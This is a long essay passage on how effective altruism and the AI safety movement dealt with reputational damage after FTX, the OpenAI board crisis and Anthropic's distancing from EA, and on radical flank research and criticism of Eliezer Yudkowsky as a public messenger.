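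Manheim and Nash were commenting on *Relationship between EA Community and AI safety*, a post by Tom Barnes (2023). It came out on 18 September 2023, ten months after the collapse, but does not mention FTX. Barnes had noticed that the two communities were becoming more intertwined, and he preferred that they become more separate. He wanted AI safety to expand among AI and machine learning researchers, and EA to expand in its other causes and as a movement in its own right. He hoped EA would come to relate to AI safety as it does to global health or animal welfare, both of which had plenty of supporters before EA existed. He called all this rough speculation.

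Much of the support for Barnes's idea came from people who wanted to protect EA from AI safety, a concern that didn't depend on FTX's collapse. One commenter quoted Will MacAskill, the philosopher who co-founded EA, as worrying that "AI safety will end up eating EA". MacAskill thought AI safety was now big enough to be its own movement. He also disliked the social pressure he had felt within EA to hold certain beliefs, including high estimates of AI risk. lilly added that people who work on global health could easily go elsewhere if EA no longer felt like a place for them. By her rough estimate, EA had spent $400 million on global health and development in 2021, while the world spent nearly $70 billion on development assistance for health alone.

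Carey's plan went further than Barnes's. He wanted separate professional communities for AI safety research, AI governance, philanthropy and so on. Their members could share ideas and apply to the same funders, but the communities would not share a brand, recruit together or run student chapters. He argued that movements motivate young idealists through social pressure and leave some of them in vulnerable situations, which attracts predators. He thought ordinary companies seldom do this because their managers generally know not to sleep with subordinates and have rules about conflicts of interest. FTX does not fit this theory well, since it was a company.

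Carey rejected the easier option of renaming EA, which he thought would be deceptive and would not help its reputation for long. He admitted that an AI safety community founded by effective altruists would probably inherit many of their problems. It might also have worse ones, because people who expect extinction can talk themselves into extreme acts such as attacking AI researchers. He still thought a new community might be a chance to start again with better habits.

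### Reasons to keep the tie

David Moss, who studied EA's reputation at the research group Rethink Priorities, replied to Carey that AI safety was not clearly in a better position than EA. He argued that FTX's collapse might have hurt work on the long-term future as much as it hurt EA, or more. A new field with the same leaders, funders and topics could also look like a rebrand, in which case Carey's own objection to renaming EA would apply to it.

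In 2024 California's legislators debated SB 1047, a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models. An opponent of the bill wrote in *The Past and Future of AI Safety* that billionaires such as Bankman-Fried had heavily backed the AI safety movement. Bankman-Fried's fund had been closed since 2022, and the bill had nothing to do with cryptocurrency. A different name for the movement would not have stopped this attack, because it was about the movement's funding, which is easy to find.

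Other objections concerned what AI safety would lose by separating from EA. Michael Plant compared EA to a university, where people learn about ways to do good and then leave to pursue one. On this view, AI safety can leave EA and still need EA to supply new people. Koehler (2025), in *Why I think building EA is important for making AI go well*, made a similar case from inside 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation. Although 80,000 Hours had made AI its focus, Koehler wanted its web team to keep teaching the ideas and ways of thinking that EA had always taught.

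Moss also feared that a movement with a single cause would develop a worse culture, because EA deliberately promotes certain virtues. Another commenter remembered animal advocacy before EA, and credited EA's funders with pushing out bad actors by attaching conditions to grants. This commenter thought the alternatives to EA looked better mainly because they were hypothetical, which is a fair warning about Carey's professional communities, since nobody had tried them. But the virtues EA promotes had not helped effective altruists see through Bankman-Fried, so it is hard to know how much protection AI safety would lose by leaving EA.

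### The 2023 working group

In March 2023 Alexander Berger of Open Philanthropy, a major funder of EA and AI safety, set up a working group on whether to promote EA or its individual causes. Its eight members included MacAskill and staff from 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs the movement's main conferences. They met twice, then anonymously rated a list of proposals. Ratings run from 0 (very strong disagreement) through 5 (neutral) to 10 (very strong agreement), unless the table gives another scale.

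| Question | Ratings |
|---|---|
| Move outreach from EA towards its separate causes (5 = no change, 10 = causes only) | Mostly 6–8, one 3 |
| Replace at least one of the main EA conferences with one on existential risk or AI risk | 7–9, mean 7.9 |
| Stop using the term "effective altruism" | 0–3 |
| Rename the EA Forum | Three gave 6–8, five gave 1–4 |
| Avoid big media campaigns for EA itself | Seven gave 6–8, one gave 4 |
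| Damage to EA's brand from FTX and related events (5 = moderate, 10 = catastrophic) | 3–6, mean 4.5 |

The members wanted to talk about AI more directly and give EA less prominence, but hardly any of them wanted to drop the EA name. FTX was only part of the reason. Six of the eight also agreed that a significant fraction of EA outreach had problematically understated how much it was motivated by existential risk. Students who join to help the poor can reasonably complain if they then find that the organisers mostly care about AI, and outreach that mentions AI from the start avoids this problem.

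All eight members had built careers in or around EA, so it is not surprising that they wanted to keep it. An organiser from EA's New York group pointed out that they rarely dealt with newcomers in person, and suspected that this had worsened their judgement. The eight had no power to decide anything. After they met, CEA looked into a conference on existential risk, and one Open Philanthropy team expected to spend a larger share of its money on particular causes, although it had begun to do so before the meeting.

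### How far the damage spread

Rethink Priorities polled Americans about EA before and after the collapse. Awareness of an obscure movement is hard to measure because some people claim to know things they have never heard of. In the 2025 poll, 8% said they had heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. The researchers therefore asked people who claimed to know EA to explain it.

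| Date | Sample | Claimed to have heard of EA | Had probably heard of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | 6,130 Americans | 19% | 2.6% |
| October 2023 | US adults | 16% | 1–3% |
| July to September 2024 | 4,890 US adults | 12% | Up to 2% |
| February to April 2025 | About 5,600 US adults | 12% | 1–2% |

The first row comes from Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective altruism* and the second from *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA*, a 2023 post disputing a YouGov poll in which 22% said yes. The other two come from *Pulse 2024* (Jamie E and Moss, 2024) and *Wave 2 of Pulse* (Jamie E and Moss, 2025). The checks varied somewhat between polls, so small differences between rows mean little, but there is no sign that FTX made EA widely known.

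Opinion among the few who knew EA was mostly favourable. In 2024, 51% of those who passed the strictest check of whether they knew EA felt positive about it and 38% felt negative. In 2025, 65–70% felt positive and 20–28% negative, depending on the check. Jamie E and Moss found no reliable change between the two years, because the groups were small (1% of 5,600 people is 56). Among people who knew EA, those who had also heard of FTX gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 for those who had not. Some of them may have first heard of EA through the scandal, so the difference does not show that learning about FTX turns admirers of EA against it.

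Even on the less favourable figures, if 2% of adults know what EA is and 28% of those dislike it, the label puts off fewer than one adult in 150. The 2025 poll also found that 20% had heard of Bankman-Fried, while about as many people claimed to have heard of MacAskill as of an invented name. Most people who remembered Bankman-Fried had apparently never connected him with EA, so a speaker's tie to the movement hardly mattered on a popular podcast.

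Students had also mostly missed the connection between FTX and EA. The June 2023 summary *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* covers interviews on university campuses between November 2022 and February 2023, in which 13 of the 233 students who had encountered EA mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. Fundraisers also guessed that donations to particular causes had hardly fallen.

Effective altruists reacted much more strongly. In a December 2022 survey, their satisfaction with the movement fell by between half a point and a point on a ten-point scale. Of the 951 people who gave ratings for both before and after the collapse, 43% were less satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Over 30% had substantially lost trust in EA's leaders or public figures.

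AnonymousEAForumAccount (2023), in *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?*, pointed out that 38% of respondents were less likely to associate with EA because of the crisis, a result the survey's own summary had left out. The post also reported that new pledges to give away part of one's income fell by about 70%, and that EA's newsletter went from gaining around 290 subscribers a month to losing around 150. Inflation, falling crypto prices and the loss of FTX's own money may explain some of these declines. 80,000 Hours later shared its figures, which held up better.

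None of these polls covered the people whose opinion mattered most to AI safety, such as machine learning researchers, technology workers, journalists and government staff. One reader of the June summary asked whether anyone planned to study the first two groups and was told there were no known plans. The summary reports claims that policy people were unusually spooked by FTX, but one of its writers, Ben West of CEA, guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimated how much outsiders cared. Carey said surveys could not persuade him that he had misread something so obvious, and another effective altruist said friendly organisations had asked not to be publicly linked with theirs.

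Both could be right. Suppose 60% of a legislature's staff know what EA is and half of those dislike it. The label would put off 30% of the staff, about fifty times the share among the general public. A campaigner who wants a law passed needs the support of staff as well as the public, so might sensibly drop the label even if voters have never heard of it.

### The OpenAI board crisis

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after Bankman-Fried's conviction, OpenAI's board announced that Sam Altman would leave as chief executive. Larks (2023) posted the news on the EA Forum the same day in *Sam Altman fired from OpenAI*. According to Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem*, two of the board's three independent directors, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had worked in the effective altruism movement.

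Three days later Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared OpenAI with FTX, since both had fallen into crisis in November under a man named Sam. Roberts said it was hard to know how much EA had contributed, but thought it a safe bet that the movement would become even less popular. He quoted Brian Armstrong, who runs the crypto exchange Coinbase and who raised the possibility that this was "some EA, decel, AI safety coup" that had destroyed $80 billion of value. ("Decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down.) Columbia Journalism Review noted that people saw Toner as a leading figure in EA.

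In *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, Lovely objected to a Semafor article whose reporters had written that EA's followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". The evidence that EA was to blame was thin. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had reportedly led the move against Altman, and Roberts could not establish that Sutskever was an effective altruist. Directors can also vote to remove a chief executive for reasons unrelated to EA.

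The crisis nevertheless brought FTX back into the news. One EA Forum user searched for articles on EA and OpenAI and listed the top results, from Bloomberg, the Wall Street Journal and others, all of which mentioned Bankman-Fried or FTX. Another user searched Twitter and found no mention of FTX until the 36th post. The first user then sorted the posts by date and found FTX in three of the first ten. Neither search reliably measures public opinion, but a politician's assistant looking up the movement that week would have found those articles.

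Carey thought the directors had broadly done the right thing by trying to oversee the company, but that the outcome had damaged relations between the AI safety community and OpenAI's staff, and to some extent the rest of Silicon Valley. The separate professional communities he proposed would probably not have prevented this. Reporters linked the directors to EA through their careers, which a new label would not have changed. Armstrong's phrase also shows that "AI safety" was starting to attract its own opponents.

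### "EA-adjacent"

After FTX collapsed, people who had once happily called themselves effective altruists began calling themselves "EA-adjacent". The phrase became a joke in the movement, and in spring 2025 it became part of a more serious argument about Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

When Wired asked Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, about EA, she replied, "I'm not the expert on effective altruism," and called it "a bit of an outdated term". burner2 (2025), in *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their connection to EA*, objected that her husband is Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded one of EA's best-known funders and had joined Anthropic in January 2025. Amanda Askell, an early employee once married to MacAskill, had told Wired that she had met effective altruists at the company but that EA was not a theme there. One reader thought this made Anthropic sound like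 Google, where an employee might occasionally meet an effective altruist in the cafeteria. Another pointed out that Askell's own website mentions her giving pledge, which she would be unlikely to leave up if she were trying to hide her past.

In an essay the EA Forum's staff reposted from his newsletter, Matt described such answers as "comically misleading", though he did not call them lies and allowed that Wired might have quoted them unfairly. His main complaint was that they don't work, because a journalist who asks an executive about EA has usually already read about the executive's connections. If getting caught in an evasion does three times as much damage as admitting the tie, evasion does less damage on average only when the chance of getting caught is below one in three, and with a prepared journalist it is much higher. Matt had no objection to people who stopped using the label.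 He suggested that anyone who is asked could say they had been involved for years and liked the core ideas, but saw their present work as distinct.

Matt thought trauma made people reluctant to identify with EA. Effective altruists had watched their movement rise and fall so quickly, he argued, that they imagined everyone else was still thinking about it, when outsiders barely knew that EA existed. Polls support his claim about outsiders. His readers suggested other motives. Some people felt that EA's leaders had betrayed them. Others disliked being lumped in with factions they disagreed with, or wanted to look impartial, as a baseball forecaster might avoid mentioning a favourite team. One reader recalled that many people in Britain who worked on EA's causes had avoided the label even before 2020. Anthropic's staff had another reason to avoid it, because many effective altruists doubt that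 anyone should be building such powerful AI. "EA-adjacent" is sometimes an accurate description, but listeners can't easily tell when.

In a footnote, Matt raised a free-rider problem in which each respectable person who drops the EA name gains a little but makes those who keep it look more suspicious, because fewer respectable people still use it. In the discussion under *Neel Nanda's Quick takes*, a user who was pleased that someone had openly identified with EA asked a few higher-status people to do the same, "if they think it isn't an outdated term".

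Some effective altruists were glad that Anthropic kept its distance from the movement. One pointed out that an AI company could easily have a scandal of its own, which would hurt EA if the public conflated the two.

Amodei later gave a different answer, telling another interviewer that a person can overlap with a political ideology in some ways without having a political affiliation. EA Forum users found this more accurate, and one suspected that Anthropic had changed its answer because so many people had laughed at the first one.

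### AI safety without effective altruism

By 2025 much of the separation had happened without anyone adopting Carey's plan. *The soul of EA is in trouble*, a post from May of that year, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now identified only as people working on AI safety. They were grateful to EA for introducing them to the problem, but wanted to build organisations and political alliances too large for a niche ideology. They left partly because AI safety had grown, and FTX had little to do with that growth.

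EA seems to have lost more from the separation than AI safety did. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* reports that AI safety groups were often displacing EA groups at universities, and that some people in AI safety expected EA to wither and did not mind. MacAskill had feared something close to this in 2023.

New campaigns had practical reasons to avoid the effective altruism (EA) label. One supporter of PauseAI, a group that wants to halt the development of more powerful AI, identified less with EA because PauseAI welcomes people who reject some EA principles. The supporter still explained the connection when asked and defended EA's values. The October 2025 statement against superintelligence attracted an even wider range of people, who did not have to agree with effective altruists about anything else.

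## Whether a movement needs one face or several

A cause can have several public faces at once, and each can change how people see the others. Most people who argued about Yudkowsky, the professors and effective altruism assumed instead that the public judges a cause by one person or one label.

In *Where is the AI safety movement?* (Waging Nonviolence, 2025), a researcher at Social Change Lab, a British group that studies protest, argued that the movement needs a leader. The civil rights movement had Martin Luther King and the climate movement has Greta Thunberg, but AI safety "has yet to find its lead vocalist." The researcher thought Hinton might have filled the role if the news cycle had not moved on, and did not mention Yudkowsky.

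The sociologist Herbert Haines also studied the civil rights movement and paid more attention to King's rivals. According to The Conversation's *How Bill McKibben's radical idea of fossil-fuel divestment transformed the climate debate*, most white Americans at first found King's message too radical, but it came to look moderate after Malcolm X entered the debate. If that is right, King benefited from not being the movement's only face.

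### Different speakers for different audiences

Several speakers can reach people whom no single speaker would. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the videos on the campaign group ControlAI's own YouTube channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with another creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme SciShow that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. View counts don't show whether anyone changed their mind, but ControlAI could hardly have reached so many people through its own channel.

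One LessWrong user proposed sending a "council of charming doomers" to the media. An EA Forum user had suggested something similar for effective altruism, reasoning that critics would find it harder to attack the whole idea if they knew how many factions it had. Both panels would offer the public a choice of personalities, but only the second would also offer a choice of opinions, because the members of the first would all expect doom.

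New speakers may not help much if they all open with extinction. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which tested AI risk messages on 1,063 people, reports that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, while risks to jobs and children did best. In a randomised trial of 3,467 British adults by Social Change Lab in March 2026, extinction scored 14 out of 100 for making people willing to act, according to the EA Forum post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*. Both studies tested messages, not speakers, and an average can hide the few people who hear about extinction and quit their jobs to work on preventing it.

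### How an extreme speaker affects a moderate one

The radical flank effect is the influence of a movement's more extreme members on support for its moderates. It is positive if the extremists make the moderates look reasonable by comparison. Russell Train, who ran the US Environmental Protection Agency in the 1970s, thanked God for the combative environmentalist David Brower because "He makes it so easy for the rest of us to be reasonable." The effect is negative if people dislike the extremists and assume the moderates are the same.

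In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines defines radicalism by how legitimate a group's aims, language and tactics seem to people outside the movement. Even insiders can disagree about how extreme a tactic is. One EA Forum user thought PauseAI's protesters made AI safety advocates look unserious by chanting that Demis Hassabis was reckless, while another found the chant pretty tame for a protest.

In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab said that radicals can draw attention to a subject so that "all boats rise" or, especially if they are violent, tarnish the whole movement. Her example of the first effect was Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic and the group said it had failed, but Social Change Lab credits it with raising the profile of home insulation, after which moderate groups won policy changes.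 Anton Leicht warned that a popular movement would put reasonable organisations at risk of being associated with "perceived crackpot protesters."

A LessWrong user who spoke bluntly about AI was reassured by the idea that a radical flank might prepare an audience for someone more moderate. The user would have stated the same opinion anyway, but worried less about doing harm.

### What the experiments found

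The best-known experimental evidence comes from *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022), which reports two online experiments, one on animal rights with 1,116 people and one on climate change with 1,656. Each participant read about two groups in the same movement. The researchers varied the first group's aims and tactics, then asked how much people supported the second, a moderate group described identically to everyone.

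In the climate experiment, a first group with moderate aims wanted to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years, while a first group with radical aims wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year. The tactics were either moderate (peaceful marches and teach-ins) or radical (damaging fossil fuel companies' property and throwing stones and bottles at their employees' cars).

| First group | Support for the moderate group, animal rights (7-point scale) | Support for the moderate group, climate (100-point scale) |
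|---|---|---|
| Moderate aims, moderate tactics | 4.90 | 68.4 |
| Moderate aims, radical tactics | 5.32 | 73.5 |
| Radical aims, moderate tactics | 5.12 | 70.2 |
| Radical aims, radical tactics | 5.17 | 72.8 |

Radical tactics increased support for the moderates by about 0.14 standard deviations in both experiments, which is a small effect. If you picked at random one person who had read about radical tactics and one who had read about moderate tactics, the first would support the moderate group more strongly about 54% of the time. Radical aims had no reliable effect on support.

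This distinction matters for Yudkowsky because his aims were extreme, but he pursued them by writing an article and going on podcasts. The nearest match in the table is a group with radical aims and moderate tactics, which raised support for the moderates by so little that chance could explain it. In the animal rights experiment, radical aims also reduced support for the group that held them from 4.46 to 2.53.

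Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that their design favours the positive effect, because people read about the moderates straight after the radicals, when the contrast was fresh. With a longer gap, people might be left with only a vague bad impression of the movement.

Other researchers have found a less consistent pattern. In *The Radical Flank*, Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave people invented newspaper articles about a British campaign over university catering (485 people) and an American campaign against fracking (455 people). A radical flank raised support for the moderates in the first experiment, but in the second it only lowered support for the radicals. When researchers surveyed 1,415 people before and after Just Stop Oil's campaign to block London's M25 motorway in November 2022, those who had become more aware of the group also identified more with Friends of the Earth. The survey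 covered real groups over two weeks, but it had no comparison group because everyone in Britain was exposed to the same news.

The effect may also fade, or depend on who is reading. Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026), in *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, used a language model to classify 2,376 German news articles and 225,121 reader comments. They tracked how attitudes to the more moderate Fridays for Future changed after coverage of Last Generation, whose members block roads, and compared this with the effect of ordinary coverage of Fridays for Future. Within 30 days, coverage of Last Generation helped Fridays for Future in news articles and in comments on left-leaning sites, but hurt it in comments on right-leaning sites. Over longer periods the benefit disappeared. Simpson and colleagues had found no difference between Republicans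 and Democrats, but people who comment on news sites are probably more partisan than paid survey respondents.

All these studies concern groups that used radical tactics. The closest parallel to Yudkowsky is Bill McKibben, a single writer who called the fossil fuel industry "Public Enemy Number One" in Rolling Stone in 2012 and campaigned for universities to sell their shares in it. Researchers who analysed 42,000 news articles from 2011 to 2015 concluded in The Conversation that his campaign did little financial damage but helped previously marginal ideas such as a carbon tax gain ground. Business papers also began to discuss "stranded assets", meaning fuel reserves that companies may never be able to sell. But Naomi Klein's more extreme call to "shred capitalism" had far less influence on the debate.

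McKibben's case suggests that radical aims can help moderates when somebody can translate them into respectable language. Yudkowsky's article included proposals that a regulator could discuss without mentioning airstrikes, such as tracking GPUs and capping the computing power used in training. But the McKibben study is observational, and other events between 2011 and 2015 may also have made journalists more interested in carbon taxes.

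Nobody seems to have run a comparable experiment with AI groups. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) covers both the pause letter and a hunger strike outside Anthropic, but a collection of cases can't show whether either changed how people saw the other.

### The pause letter and the TIME article

The pause letter, which made a moderate demand, and Yudkowsky's article, which made an extreme one, both came out on 29 March 2023. This looks like a natural test of whether a movement needs one face or several.

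If the flank effect was positive, people who knew about both the letter and the article should have supported the six-month pause more than people who knew only about the letter, and rated the letter as less extreme, because a six-month pause sounds modest next to an airstrike. If it was negative, they should have supported the pause less and rated the letter as more extreme, because they would have concluded that people who want to pause AI also want airstrikes. The experiments on radical aims favour a third possibility, that the article hardly changed people's views of the letter.

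It is unclear whether readers saw the airstrikes in Eliezer Yudkowsky's Time article as part of his aim or as a tactic for achieving it. Strictly, they were part of the aim, since governments, not activists, would carry them out. But readers who thought the article was a "call for violence" may have reacted as if he were proposing a tactic.

The available data can't separate these possibilities. The letter and the article came out together, so the public was never aware of only one of them. People who read both were also unusually interested in AI and may already have had stronger opinions. Hinton's departure from Google and the extinction statement followed within nine weeks.

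The effect would also have been very hard to detect in a national poll. If the article had the full effect that radical tactics had in the experiments, support for a pause might rise from 50% to about 56% among people who had heard of both. If one adult in ten had heard of both, national support would rise by about half a percentage point. A comparison of two polls of 1,000 people can miss a change of four points.

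Peter Doocy came closest to presenting the two positions side by side when he asked the White House press secretary about the letter and then about Yudkowsky's prediction. She did not say that a six-month pause sounded reasonable by comparison, but press secretaries seldom endorse anything on the spot.

Yudkowsky might not have welcomed a positive effect either, because an article that won support for the letter but discredited an indefinite halt would have helped a policy he expected to fail.

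### Richard Stallman and the men in suits

A commenter under *please be serious* defended Yudkowsky by comparing him to Richard Stallman, the eccentric programmer who founded the free software movement. That movement holds that users should be free to study, change and share the programs they run. The commenter wrote that it had respectable intellectuals in public view at the same time as Stallman. Those in business suits won over people who like that style, while Stallman gave "outliers a place to sink their teeth into". The commenter was not a fan of Yudkowsky, but thought the outliers he attracted had been unusually good at spreading his ideas.

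The post's author replied that most people know little about AI safety, so it made more sense to appeal to the general public than to "steam punk enthusiasts". This assumes that advocates have to choose, which the commenter disputed. John Sherman entered the movement through the TIME article and went on to make videos for ordinary people, which is some evidence for the commenter's view.

The analogy is weaker here because the two movements need different things. A few thousand enthusiastic programmers can write useful software, and a company can install it without knowing or caring who Stallman is. A group of that size can't halt AI without governments, which also have to care about everyone else's opinion. Recruiting outliers therefore helped free software much more than it could help Yudkowsky's treaty.

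From 1998, the more businesslike advocates of free software also used a separate name, "open source", and promoted it mostly on practical grounds such as reliability. Stallman complained that they had left out freedom, which to him was the whole point, so their success was only partly a success for him. Someone who wants AI development to stop could make the same complaint if companies adopt the language of safety and keep building AI. Free software's success doesn't show that Stallman's manner helped, since the movement might have done even better with a smoother founder. The commenter admitted that Yudkowsky was arguably a worse representative of his movement than Stallman was of his.

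### When several voices help

The flank experiments worked under conditions that real movements often lack. Participants read separate descriptions of two groups with different names, and answered questions to check that they had understood. The public gets no such help telling AI groups apart. Stop AI and PauseAI have similar names and both want to halt the technology, but according to PauseAI, Stop AI's founders left PauseAI because its leaders would not let them break the law. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* describes three Stop AI protesters being arrested for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices.

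Simpson and colleagues expected the positive effect to be stronger if moderates tried to make the difference clear, but opponents can just as easily blur it. In April 2026, a man who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server carried out an attack. Transformer reported that PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence, but anyone who wanted to discredit the group could still quote his messages.

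People also have to hear the moderates. Everyone in the flank experiments read about a moderate group, but someone who had only heard Yudkowsky on Bankless had no moderate to compare him with. That listener was closer to the participants in *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*. Across three experiments, extreme tactics, including inflammatory language, reduced support for the cause because people identified less with the movement. Von Wendt's idea of pairing Bengio with Yudkowsky in a debate would at least have ensured that the audience heard both.

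An extreme speaker is most likely to harm a movement when people think he represents all of it. *Strength in Weakness*, a conference paper on groups as different as Hamas and the Industrial Workers of the World, argues that weak radical flanks make a movement's centre look moderate, while strong ones damage its credibility and muddle its message. Many listeners saw Yudkowsky as the centre of the AI safety movement until Hinton and Bengio spoke up.

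By September 2026, US public radio had a guide to the factions. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) described a range of competing voices instead of two sides. The picture at the top showed six people, including Hinton, Steve Bannon and Anthropic's Dario Amodei, but not Yudkowsky.

The radical flank had also turned to more drastic tactics. *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (Pho, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026 Elliot Callender, aged 22, reached the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. Yudkowsky's methods are conventional by comparison, so he may now look more moderate than he did in 2023 without having changed his demands.

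## Objections to policing messengers

Policing messengers means pressing fellow advocates to change their dress, tone, claims or affiliations, or to stop speaking in public, for the sake of the cause. Herd did this when he told Yudkowsky to step aside as the public face of AI alignment. Other LessWrong users thought such criticism was unfair, pointless or more damaging than the faults themselves.

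The critics wanted different things from Yudkowsky. Taking off his hat would make appearances slightly less fun for him and leave his argument unchanged. Softening his tone would take more effort and might weaken the warning. Quoting lower odds than he believed would be lying, and if he stopped appearing, audiences would not hear from him. So even if he was right to wear the hat and state his real odds, that would not excuse writing an unclear sentence in TIME or skipping preparation.

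### The fedora

In spring 2023 Yudkowsky wore a fedora, a hat that people online associate with resentful, misogynistic young men. The Eye of Sauron post had evidently counted it among the easy things to fix. One commenter strongly disagreed, mainly because they thought nobody should obsess over people's appearance or ask them to be less than themselves. To the commenter, such requests felt fake, like your mother telling you not to go out dressed like that. The commenter also objected on strategic grounds, thinking that the stereotype mattered to some people on the internet but hardly to the average American, a politician or an AI researcher, and suspected that Yudkowsky knew about it and wore the hat on purpose.

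Someone replied that preventing doom and teaching the public that a fedora is just a hat were both worthwhile but unrelated goals, and that the first was a little more important. They told Yudkowsky to "lose your pride and ditch the fedora" if going without it made him any more likely to save the world.

That reply works only if the hat did some harm. The defender wanted to judge the harm by how many viewers had the bad association, and agreed that wearing a Soviet flag on a podcast would be different. The critic came to agree for the most part, conceding that the stereotype was probably a "Very Online thing" and that most regular people wouldn't care, but still thought it a little safer not to wear the hat.

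The critic also adapted an old proverb: when a wise man points at a world-ending AI, an idiot looks at his hat. People who dislike this kind of criticism can apply the proverb to the commenters, who were also looking at the hat when they could have been attending to the argument. The commenters spent only a trivial amount of time on it. If the hat distracted 1% of two million viewers for one minute each, the viewers lost more than 300 hours in total, which is surely more than the commenters spent. But a public complaint about a hat also draws it to the attention of people who hadn't noticed it.

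People kept noticing Yudkowsky's golden hat. *The Hats of LessOnline* compares the labels and brims of decoy copies from a 2026 gathering of the LessWrong community and describes an Amazon search for the likely brands.

The 2023 exchange ended with the defender admitting a mistake about Yudkowsky's motives. Yudkowsky had written on Twitter that he wore the fedora because he liked how it looked, and that he was open to suggestions for other hats. A friend suggesting a better hat might have achieved more than the whole thread.

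### Whether anyone had the standing to complain

No organisation had appointed Yudkowsky as a spokesman, so none could dismiss him. A commenter under the 2026 post *please be serious* wrote that telling people how to dress, whom to talk to or how to live always felt authoritarian. Yudkowsky denied that he represented his followers, which supports this view. If he speaks only for himself, other people who worry about AI have no right to make him withdraw from public life.

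The post's author answered that Yudkowsky's clothes would be nobody's business if he were not a public figure. Other advocates have to live with the impression he leaves. People don't need authority over someone to complain about how his conduct affects them, and a forum post can't compel anyone to do anything. Lack of authority is a good objection to ordering someone to retire, a poor objection to complaining about him, and no objection to correcting him, because anyone may point out that a statement is false.

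Pressure to conform matters more when it comes from people who control access. A LessWrong user who talked to many people in AI policy while evaluating grants reported that almost all of them worried about newcomers "poisoning the well". In the user's example, some enthusiastic young people get meetings with congressional staff, propose a licensing scheme, and reveal that they don't know which proposals could pass. The staff are polite, then laugh about it over drinks. When an established think tank proposes much the same scheme six months later, the staff already associate the idea with fools.

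The user thought this effect was real, but suspected that the fear of it also pushed everyone in Washington to say the same things and keep their more alarming beliefs private. But one person at an established organisation had told the user they wanted a new advocacy group that would deliberately not coordinate its messages with theirs. Nobody had appointed the policy people either. Yudkowsky could ignore criticism on LessWrong, but a newcomer who wants a job or an introduction from the policy people has to take their disapproval seriously.

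### Criticizing the person who did the most

One reader was surprised that the Eye of Sauron post had so many upvotes. The reader wrote that it blamed the person who had contributed the most to warning humanity about AI, and that anyone who blamed Yudkowsky should probably blame everyone else too. The reader would have preferred a post about what people in general could have done.

The objection is partly about fairness and partly about incentives. Critics wrote a thread about how badly Yudkowsky's several long interviews had gone, but did not complain about researchers who had never given one. People invited to speak could easily conclude that it is safer to decline, even though the critics themselves wanted more speakers to come forward.

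But exempting whoever has done the most would protect the speaker whose mistakes reach the most people. Yudkowsky had given most of the podcast interviews at issue, so writing about such interviews in general would have been odd. The post's author wanted other people to help him, which does not suggest an attempt to drive him out. Nobody in these threads named a person whom criticism of Yudkowsky had frightened off, and it did not frighten Yudkowsky himself, who was wearing stranger hats three years later. If it deters anyone, it is more likely to be someone with no reputation yet, who would not be in the threads to say so.

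### Oddness as a sign of sincerity

Some people thought a more polished Yudkowsky would be less believable. A commenter in 2026 suspected that modern audiences are fed up with a professional elite trained to sell nonsense convincingly, so a speaker who looks a bit casual or cheap might do no harm. The commenter called this an empirical question and admitted having no proof, but would have bet on it.

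*please be serious* asked whether the commenter lived in the San Francisco Bay Area. It said that people its author knew in Florida wouldn't mind casual clothes in a debate but would be distracted by a steampunk costume. An old sweater suggests that a speaker hasn't thought about his image, whereas goggles and a decorated hat suggest that he has thought about it a good deal. Yudkowsky may simply like hats, but a stranger wouldn't know that.

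Companies can also manufacture oddness, and publicists will start recommending it if audiences come to trust eccentrics. The fedora's defender had cited Liquid Death, a $700 million drinks company that sells fizzy water under a menacing name, as proof that a bad image can be an asset. The company better illustrates how carefully a business can plan to look as if it doesn't care.

The sincerity argument is more convincing about candour than about clothes or preparation. Listeners who discover that a speaker has played down his fears have reason to doubt the rest of what he says, but few would feel deceived to learn that he had brought notes.

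### Salamon on PR and reputation

Anna Salamon's *“PR” is corrosive; “reputation” is not* (2021) makes an argument about honesty that LessWrong users still cite when someone suggests better public relations. She thought that people who protect their reputation, or their honour, try to meet a fixed standard and be known for it. Her example is the Lannisters in *Game of Thrones*, who always pay their debts. In her view, people who manage PR have no such standard and instead try to predict and avoid words or actions that might upset "people", especially the media.

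Somebody who is trying not to upset anyone never knows when the job is done, because there is always another person to imagine being upset, whereas somebody who has promised to pay a debt knows when it is paid. Salamon thought this uncertainty led people to fear imagined threats and in the end to communicate almost nothing. She also noticed that people think of PR as a skill for outside consultants, whose advice they nervously follow, whereas they can judge for themselves what honour requires. In a later comment on the EA Forum, Salamon wrote that she wanted people in the community to say what they think is true and attend to the parts of their reputation they really care about, "but not to worry about PR as such."

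Her distinction between reputation and PR helps sort the criticisms of Yudkowsky. He wanted to be known for stating his beliefs exactly, so clarifying the nuclear sentence in the TIME article would have helped his reputation in her sense, while quoting a lower probability of doom than he believed would have damaged it. Giving up the fedora to avoid sneers would have been PR, but it would not have made him less honest. The argument that image management erodes honesty is therefore much stronger against pressure to change his claims than against pressure to change his clothes.

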